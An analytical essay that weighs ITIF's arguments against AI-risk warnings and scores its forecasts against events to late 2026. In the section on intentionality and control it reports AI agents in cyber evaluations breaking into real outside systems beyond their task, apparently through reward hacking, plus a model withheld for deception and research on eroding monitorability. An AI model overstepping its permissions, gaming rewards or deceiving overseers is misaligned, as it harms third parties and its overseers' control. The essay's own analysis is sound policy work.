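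The theory also explains the executives better than it explains their staff. Coxon gave up his equity, and about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

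## Whether past false alarms make a new warning less credible

ITIF's recommendations on AI changed between 2015 and 2026, but the same argument lies behind them. ITIF has never set it out in steps, which would look roughly like this:

1. People have often feared that a new technology would do terrible harm.
2. Those fears nearly always turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated.
3. The warning that AI could wipe out humanity is another fear of a new technology.
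4. So it is probably false or greatly exaggerated too.

In his September 2026 reply for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro came close to stating that past false alarms make a new warning less credible. He wrote that history is "full of warnings about catastrophic possibilities that never materialized". His examples included the fears that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world and that a particle collider would create a black hole and swallow the planet.

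A real alarm can follow many false ones, so past false alarms don't prove that the warning about AI is false. But ITIF only needs to show that the warning is probably false, which is a claim about how often such fears come true.

### The argument as a base rate

The best version of the argument treats history as a base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way. A doctor knows that very few headaches come from brain tumours, so she starts from that low figure and revises it if a scan shows something. Similarly, a legislator who can't judge a technical argument about machine goals can start from how often past alarms about technology were right, and depart from that figure only for a good reason.

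Starting from a historical base rate is sensible because it protects people from being carried away by a vivid story and doesn't require them to understand the technology. It also puts some pressure on critics, who need another starting point if they reject the base rate. In an exchange in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a defender of historical rates fairly complains that the other side will "offer no other basis for estimating such rates".

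However, the rate of false alarms depends on which past warnings are counted. Alarms over entertainment, alarms over industrial chemicals, warnings from a technology's own makers and prophecies of the end of the world would all give different rates, and the warning about AI has something in common with each. A base rate is a reason to be sceptical at first, but the particulars still need to be examined, just as a doctor who knows the base rate of a disease still looks at the scan.

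### Counting only the failures

ITIF's histories of the camera, the phonograph and the cinema are collections of panics, so they can't be used to calculate how often warnings prove right. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer were all useful products, and people who warned about them were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on hazards like these, has a chapter on leaded petrol. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a United Nations estimate that action on ozone since 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

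A list of disasters is just as one-sided. Every case in the agency's first volume, from 2001, was a real hazard that authorities had been slow to act on. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume.

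The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. To assess that evidence, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and then journal articles.

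| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

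The four false alarms were all American. Officials required a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. They were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected. In 1976 they set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, and officials suspended it after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

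The figure of four out of 88 doesn't mean that only 5% of warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner sampled complaints about false alarms, not warnings in general. They also counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it. This excludes the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was false and frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, because no government restricted the vaccine. ITIF's theory is about public fear, so that case should count when testing it. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain cases were false, the total would be 47 out of 88, or 53%.

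The "real" risks are also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the classification in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

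Even so, the study weakens the second step of ITIF's argument. The study's cases, which critics of regulation had put forward as false alarms, included the destruction of the ozone layer, asbestos in schools, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. If people who collect false alarms make mistakes this large, someone outside ITIF should check its collection before anyone uses it to estimate how often warnings are false.

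In the blog post *the doomers were right*, algon33 points out that many warnings people now laugh at came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution. algon33 still thinks the benefits of most such changes outweighed the harm. That is a good defence of looms and coffee houses, and of ITIF's general optimism, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

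### Warnings that people acted on

Sometimes a warning doesn't come true because people acted on it. Hansen and Tickner give the example of cured meat. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. A ban would have been dangerous, because nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing substances. Twenty years later, two critics listed the episode among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

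The year-2000 bug is a more disputed case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900, and people feared failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent years repairing the software, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth, while programmers said their repairs had prevented it. Sceptics point out that countries that prepared late, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had already made for other customers. Both sides are probably partly right. The fault was real, but some of the repair money went on systems that would have worked anyway or that engineers could have fixed after they failed.

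Henwood raised this objection to ITIF in 2015, and Grady and Castro partly accepted it in 2023. It means that a successful warning can be counted as a false one when calculating the base rate. Cured meat is a convincing example of a successful warning because it involves a known chemical reaction, a specific remedy and a measured result, but nobody has similar evidence for the claim that jazz caused tooth decay.

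### Survivors and early warnings

No extinction warning in the historical record can have come true, however large the danger was, because nobody would be left to look back on one that did. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made this point about natural disasters. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this does not show that planet-destroying events are very rare. Even if such events typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be on a planet that had been lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of such disasters.

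Tegmark and Bostrom found evidence that avoids the problem. The other planets in the solar system and very old stars still exist, although their destruction need not have killed anyone on Earth. Earth also formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were common, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed much earlier. They used this to calculate that such events hit a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They added that the limit doesn't generally apply to disasters that require a certain technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. A disaster caused by AI would also require new technology, so the limit doesn't generally apply to it either.

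This means that humanity's survival is very weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, but it doesn't make extinction more likely. ITIF can still point out that smaller disasters leave survivors. If new machines regularly killed millions of people by acting on their own, people would remember, so the absence of such events is modest evidence in ITIF's favour.

Castro noted that Musk and others have been giving the same warnings about AI for over a decade, and readers may feel that they have cried wolf. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog essay, compares this to a doctor whose patient is taking an untested drug. She warns him that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time he is fine. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Her earlier warnings weren't wrong, because she had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

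The essay gives a rule for how much credibility people should lose after a false alarm. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step, another gives none, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. After three safe steps, the first theory's probability falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had given a 98% chance, a single safe step would have lowered its probability to about 2%. People who were nearly certain of disaster by a date that has passed should therefore lose most of their credibility, while people who gave modest odds should lose little. By the same calculation, if an observer thought Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate and a rival estimate of zero equally likely to be right, ten uneventful years would lower the probability of Hubinger's from 50% to about 47%.

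The essay applies this reasoning only to dangers that grow, as a drug's danger grows with the dose. It assumes that AI will become dangerous at some level of capability, but its examples are hacking important systems and helping terrorists, which are far short of extinction. Someone could accept the reasoning and still doubt that AI would kill everyone at any level of capability.

### The collider and grey goo

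The fear about the Large Hadron Collider is ITIF's best example of a false alarm about the end of the world. The machine smashes protons together at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, it might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, but critics asked what would happen if they didn't, since a stable black hole trapped inside the Earth might slowly consume it.

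In her 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Omaar wrote that "experts indulged the fantasy" and cited a 2001 paper co-written by the physicist Steven Giddings that called such colliders "black hole factories". Giddings later did much to answer the fear. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), he and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that the black holes were stable and worked out the consequences.

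They began with cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, they would have been doing so for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving extremely fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano showed that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even at that speed. The planet's survival therefore rules out danger from charged black holes, but not from neutral ones, which might not stop.

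For neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to catch them. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions start to change how gravity behaves. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

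Even this argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. They wrote the full probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A for its safety, as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million, and the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar objection to Michelangelo Mangano's remark about a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance that this figure is wrong must be far larger.

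Such mistakes happen. An earlier collider in New York State had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored the survivorship problem. They corrected the safety case and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, each of which still works if the previous one fails, but they thought the safety report for the new collider should not be the last word. The reassurance also applied to only one machine. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov set out to redo the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016).

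Castro is right that leftover uncertainty didn't make a black hole probable. But people could reasonably dismiss the fear because physicists had investigated it, and their calculations didn't rely on the history of earlier panics. Dismissing fears about AI on similar grounds would require a reason to expect safety that doesn't depend on the system behaving well. There is no natural evidence to draw on, since no species has lived alongside machines far more capable than itself. Researchers might instead find a way to read a system's goals even when it tries to hide them, or show that their containment holds against systems much stronger than the ones they release. They might also discover a limit on what intelligence can achieve without human help. Ideally, they would have more than one of these safeguards, so that a single mistake would not be fatal.

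ITIF can reply that the feared collider disaster was specific enough for its risk to be calculated, and the feared AI disaster is not. Omaar quoted a survey that found it "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". The complaint is reasonable, and people who warn about AI should say how they expect the disaster to happen. But when a danger is vague, people can underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

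Grey goo is a weaker example of a false alarm. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could turn whatever they touched into copies of themselves until nothing else was left. Nobody has built such a machine, so the fear hasn't been tested. It may well be mistaken, but the world's survival doesn't show that, just as the absence of plane crashes in 1850 didn't show that flying was safe.

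### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how new evidence combines with a low base rate. Suppose that only one in 1,000 warnings of technological catastrophe is true, meaning that the disaster will happen unless people prevent it. This very low rate favours ITIF. Now suppose that the people who build the technology join in the warning in half of the cases where the danger is real, and in one in 20 of the cases where it isn't, perhaps because they are mistaken or want attention.

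Suppose that out of a million warnings, 1,000 are true and 999,000 are false, and that the builders join 500 of the true ones and 49,950 of the false ones. Then 500 of the 50,450 warnings they join are true, or about 1%. Their support makes a warning ten times as likely to be true, but it is still 99% likely to be false. If the predicted disaster would kill all eight billion people, a 1% chance means an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

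The result depends most on how much more often builders warn about real dangers than about imaginary ones. The example assumes ten times as often. ITIF could argue for a lower figure, because executives may profit from making their product sound powerful, and because researchers in the same laboratories influence each other, so hundreds of signatures represent far fewer independent opinions. Andrew Ng and other experts also disagree with the warning. The results for different assumptions follow.

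| Share of such warnings that are true | If builders warn twice as often when the danger is real | If they warn ten times as often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2% (160 million expected deaths) | 9% (730 million) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% (16 million) | 1% (80 million) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% (160,000) | 0.01% (800,000) |

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) describes a case in which the builders were right. Engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They argued for hours against the launch in January 1986, but managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because those engineers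 had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that the AI warnings are about. Still, most of the people in ITIF's histories who feared the gramophone or the novel had built neither, so those cases are weak evidence of how often builders' warnings come true.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Every figure in the table is far above that.

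Ord and colleagues' formula gives a similar result for someone who finds ITIF's argument convincing. Suppose she concludes from past panics that the risk of extinction is one in a million, but allows a 10% chance that past panics are the wrong comparison. If they are, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the chance that the comparison is wrong.

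### The objection that any dire claim would qualify

If a tiny probability of a huge loss is enough to justify a demand, people could justify almost any demand by predicting a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger gets a man to hand over his wallet by promising or threatening something enormous. Price sees a hint of the same complaint in a NASA manager's reply to the engineers, "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

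Ord and colleagues considered the extreme fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out completely, but there is no plausible way for it to happen. *Not* dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Price answers that a practical decision has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that for AI the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny".

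Price's second answer won't persuade ITIF, since Castro objects that those probabilities have no empirical basis. A better answer comes from the worked example. A stranger can threaten to destroy the world whether or not he is able to, so his threat is almost no evidence that he can, and threatening ten worlds doesn't make it more credible. A warning deserves attention when people who understand the technology would be much less likely to give it if it were false, and when they can describe how the harm would happen.

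That excludes the pencil and the mugger, but it leaves no clear threshold below which a risk can be ignored. In the bottom row of the table, the warning is at least 99.99% likely to be false, yet the expected loss is still hundreds of thousands of lives. A government that acted on every such claim, whatever the cost, would do little else. The size of the loss justifies cheap measures such as research and testing, which ITIF supports, even when the probability is low. An expensive measure, such as a slowdown, also has to reduce the risk enough to be worth its cost.

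## How ITIF's forecasts about AI compare with events up to December 2026

ITIF has been making claims about AI since 2015, so some of them can now be checked against events. Few included a date or a number. A forecast is borne out if events match its plain meaning, contradicted if they conflict with it, and undecided if the period it covers hasn't ended or its wording is too vague to tell what would count against it.

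| Year | ITIF's claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Machines will lack intentionality for a very long time | Undecided, because ITIF never said how to recognise it |
| 2016 | Alarm about AI will discourage investment | Contradicted for private money, unclear for public research |
| 2016 | People would never build human-level machines unless they were largely safe | Undecided, with some discouraging early signs |
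| 2018 | Human-level AI is about as likely within a century as an asteroid destroying the Earth | Undecided, but far too confident |
| 2023 | Language models only parrot existing text | Contradicted |
| 2023 | Machines won't surpass general human intelligence for a very long time, if ever | Undecided |
| 2023 | AI turning on people is science fiction, and humans will keep ultimate control | Humans have kept control, but AI agents have attacked real targets that nobody told them to attack |
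| 2023 | Fears of imminent mass unemployment are hyperbolic | Borne out so far |
| 2023 | Fears about misinformation are overblown | Largely borne out for the 2024 elections, undecided since |
| 2023 | Linking a suicide to a chatbot repeats an old panic | Contradicted as a reason to dismiss the subject, though causation is unproven |

### Language models as parrots

In their 2023 report, Grady and Castro wrote that large language models have no conscious thought and "instead parrot data they have been exposed to". When a US senator said that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, they replied that it was only parroting what people had already written about chemistry.

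A new proof is a good test of this claim, because a model can't copy it from anywhere. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a formula's estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had accepted the proof.

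The proof was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A model that contributes a missing step to a previously unknown proof is doing more than repeating its training data.

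In September OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, called it "an incredible accomplishment to say the least" and noted that OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were then working on related results, using a programme of research that two other mathematicians had started. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. All of these results draw on earlier ideas, as nearly all human mathematics does.

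Grady and Castro offered parroting as an account of how language models work in general, and it does not fit later models of the same broad kind. They could fairly defend the chemistry example by saying that they were describing the chatbots of 2023, and they were right that ChatGPT had not *decided* to teach itself anything. The proofs do not bear on their other point, about consciousness.

Grady and Castro also caught a critic, the linguist Noam Chomsky, making a worse mistake in the same direction. Chomsky had written that the predictions of such systems would "always be superficial and dubious", because he thought the systems couldn't grasp syntax. He expected a chatbot to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to other people. Grady and Castro replied that ChatGPT recognised both possible meanings. This was a weak test, since linguists had discussed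 the sentence for decades and ChatGPT's training data probably included some of those discussions. Still, Chomsky's prediction proved wrong in less than four years.

### Human-level machines and household robots

In a June 2023 essay for ITIF, Moschella wrote that machine intelligence surpassing humans in general "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". Only three and a half years have passed, so he may still be right. He then promised "plenty of time to gauge the best path forward", and that reassurance now looks much weaker.

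The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found AI systems matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by September 2026 Anthropic was saying AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Anthropic's word "leads" could mean anything from choosing the experiments to running a list of them. Even on a modest reading, AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI.

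Progress in the physical world has been slower. In his September 2026 reply for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro wrote that AI systems do impressive professional and scientific work but "still struggle with open-ended real-world environments". Some evidence supports him. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

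The same result counts against a prediction Manuela Veloso made at ITIF's 2015 debate. CIO reported her saying that robots good at football would be able to do nothing else. She was right that physical tasks would stay hard, but she expected every skill to need its own machine. By 2026, one model not built for robotics could attempt ten different tasks in a humanoid body and also write essays and software.

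Atkinson's own predictions about timing are harder to score. In December 2015 he said full autonomy was "more like a century than a decade" away. A decade later, AI agents work for long stretches unsupervised, but people still set their tasks and pay for the computers they run on. He was therefore right that full autonomy would take more than a decade, but his estimate of about a century can't be checked until about 2115.

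Atkinson's 2018 comparison with an asteroid has fared worse. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. Eight years of evidence can't refute a probability for a century, but anyone who still accepts the comparison has to be 99.9999% sure that nobody will build human-level AI before 2118. Nothing since 2018 justifies that much confidence, and Atkinson didn't have the evidence for it then either.

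### Intentionality and control

Atkinson said in 2015 that machines would be intelligent but would not have "intentionality" for a very long time. If he meant a will of their own, nobody has shown that any AI system has one, and it isn't clear what evidence would show it. If he meant the ability to pursue a goal by means nobody suggested, machines had it by 2026.

The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents took some of Hugging Face's private code, and also got into accounts at other companies and parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says they were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. It also found that its training may have encouraged them, since models had sometimes earned rewards when they solved a task in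 a way their developers had not intended.

On this account, the agents were only trying to pass the test and had no grudge against Hugging Face. That fits Atkinson's view that machines have no will of their own, but it also fits Stuart Russell's point that a machine can do harm without one. Even if Atkinson was right that machines would lack a will, he was wrong to find that reassuring.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. When the alert came, the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has since accepted that it could have responded faster to some of these early signs. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

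In August AISI, whose job is to look for such behaviour, disclosed a similar incident in one of its own cybersecurity tests. In a small number of runs, agents had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor the tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the end of September.

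Moschella's 2023 forecast that people would stay in control has held for three and a half years on the outcome that matters most. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and none has seized power or killed large numbers of people on its own initiative. The damage in July was small.

He also dismissed the danger as science fiction. That is harder to defend now that agents from several organisations have acted against outsiders in ways their operators did not intend. These cases are some evidence about whether people could keep control of much stronger systems, but the evidence is limited. Most of the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, so they had more reason to break into systems than an agent that books hotel rooms would.

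Atkinson's other reassurance, in 2016, was that people would never build machines as intelligent as humans unless the machines were "largely safe". Nobody can strictly test this until someone is able to build one, but OpenAI provided some support for it in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

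This is how Atkinson expected careful companies to behave, and OpenAI gave up a product launch to do it. But OpenAI discovered the faults only after it had built the model. Also, the model mainly responsible for what happened in July was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so a decision about whether to sell it would have made no difference. Atkinson's promise was about what people would build, and a safety check before release can't fulfil it because the model has already been built.

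Catching such faults may also be getting harder. In May 2026 AISI warned that the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode unless developers intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read. They state that "alignment is not solved", but they also say that monitoring is now common and treat it as worth improving. Their findings are therefore a reason to spend more on oversight, not a sign that it has already failed.

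### Jobs

In 2023, Grady and Castro called fears of "imminent mass unemployment" hyperbolic and showed that the press had exaggerated. Vice claimed in a headline that 80% of American workers would see their jobs "impacted" by OpenAI's models. The researchers had found that about 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, which might mean only that an accountant writes emails faster. Atkinson told the Senate the same year that the panic over jobs was "not warranted", citing ITIF's measurements of how quickly occupations had shrunk in past decades.

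More than three years later, there is no mass unemployment. The Washington Examiner's *The AI ‘job apocalypse’ that never came*, an opinion piece, cites research by the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages grew faster between 2023 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. This finding favors ITIF's view, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth. Exposed occupations include much well-paid office work, which may have been growing for other reasons.

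The evidence on young workers is less favorable to ITIF. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

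Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI barely affects. Something other than AI must explain at least that part of the decline, and it could also explain some of what the French and American researchers saw.

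These findings can all be true. An employer who expects AI to do a trainee's work may not replace the last trainee, so no one loses a job and total headcount hardly changes. This hurts the people who would have been hired, but the harm takes years to show up in the unemployment rate, if it ever does. ITIF was right that AI would not cause mass unemployment over this period. Atkinson's broader claim from 2016, that AI will have no effect on the overall number of jobs, needs a much longer test, because the systems of 2026 can do far more office work than those of 2023 and most companies are still working out how to use them.

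### Misinformation

Grady and Castro accepted that misinformation was a legitimate risk but thought the fears about it "overblown". They were answering Gordon Crovitz of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Crovitz had said that ChatGPT would be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation the internet had ever seen.

The elections of 2024 were the first large test of ITIF's forecasts, and the results mostly matched them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from around the world in which somebody had used AI during an election. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. For example, some candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, looked for AI-generated fakes that had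 spread widely and found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections. It found no sign that they had changed the results.

Both studies counted only fakes that someone had noticed, so they would miss any good enough to pass as real. They also provide little evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which fact-checkers can't see.

Later experiments tested how well chatbots persuade people in conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot arguing for one of the candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial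 intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

The second finding is the worrying one, because a campaign that cares only about winning would have no reason to correct it. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, so the results may not apply to people who have no interest in doing so, and no study has shown that chatbots have swung a real election. ITIF's verdict was sound for the fake pictures and recordings of 2024, but it is too early to extend it to persuasive chatbots. There is also no proof that deepfakes have driven people back to trusted news sources, as Moschella hoped they would.

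### Chatbots and suicide

In March 2023 The Brussels Times reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot for weeks. His widow blamed the chatbot. Grady and Castro wrote that the newspaper was "dangerously implying a causal link" and repeating what people once said about novels. They had in mind stories like that of Cecile Guimaraes, a 16-year-old whose father forbade her to spend time with young men. When she killed herself, a newspaper blamed "sentimental novels."

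ITIF had a point about the limits of a single newspaper story, since suicide usually has several causes and one family's account can't separate them. But attention to the subject did not fade as the panic over novels had.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. Parents in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's death, and more families followed. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the 16-year-old's death.

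None of this proves that a chatbot caused a death. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a judge deciding whether to let it proceed assumes they are true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it doesn't want a jury to hear about a child's death. Because those cases settled, no court has ruled on causation in them.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. The figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made them better or worse, and many would have felt the same without it. In a study in Psychiatric Services, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions much as clinicians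 would want, but were inconsistent on those in between.

A chatbot can also help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults, in which those who used a chatbot the researchers had designed for therapy had a larger reduction in symptoms of depression than those on a waiting list. Whether chatbots do more good than harm probably depends a lot on how companies design them and who uses them.

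The comparison with novels fails because a novel has the same words for every reader, while a chatbot responds to what each person tells it. If a user says he wants to die, its reply can be better or worse. Companies can change those replies and have since done so, adding parental controls and other protections for teenagers. Lawmakers who had followed the 2023 report's advice would have treated the first warning as a repeat of the dime-novel scare and waited for it to pass.

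### Investment

When ITIF announced the Luddite Award in January 2016, it argued that panic could hold AI back "by discouraging more robust public and private investment". Of the forecasts listed here, the one about private investment was the most clearly wrong.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put the four companies' total for 2025 at about $410 billion. In 2015, American venture capitalists invested $2.39 billion in AI start-ups. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later ones cover the companies' own spending, including Amazon's warehouses, while the 2015 one covers investment in start-ups, but no adjustment for this would turn the increase into a decline.

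Hashim and colleagues cite a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so ITIF can't say that the alarm never reached the public. This is close to what Atkinson had feared, yet investment continued. Two days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Digital Journal, described optimism about AI as the main driver of the past year's stock market gains, despite a war with Iran and rising energy prices.

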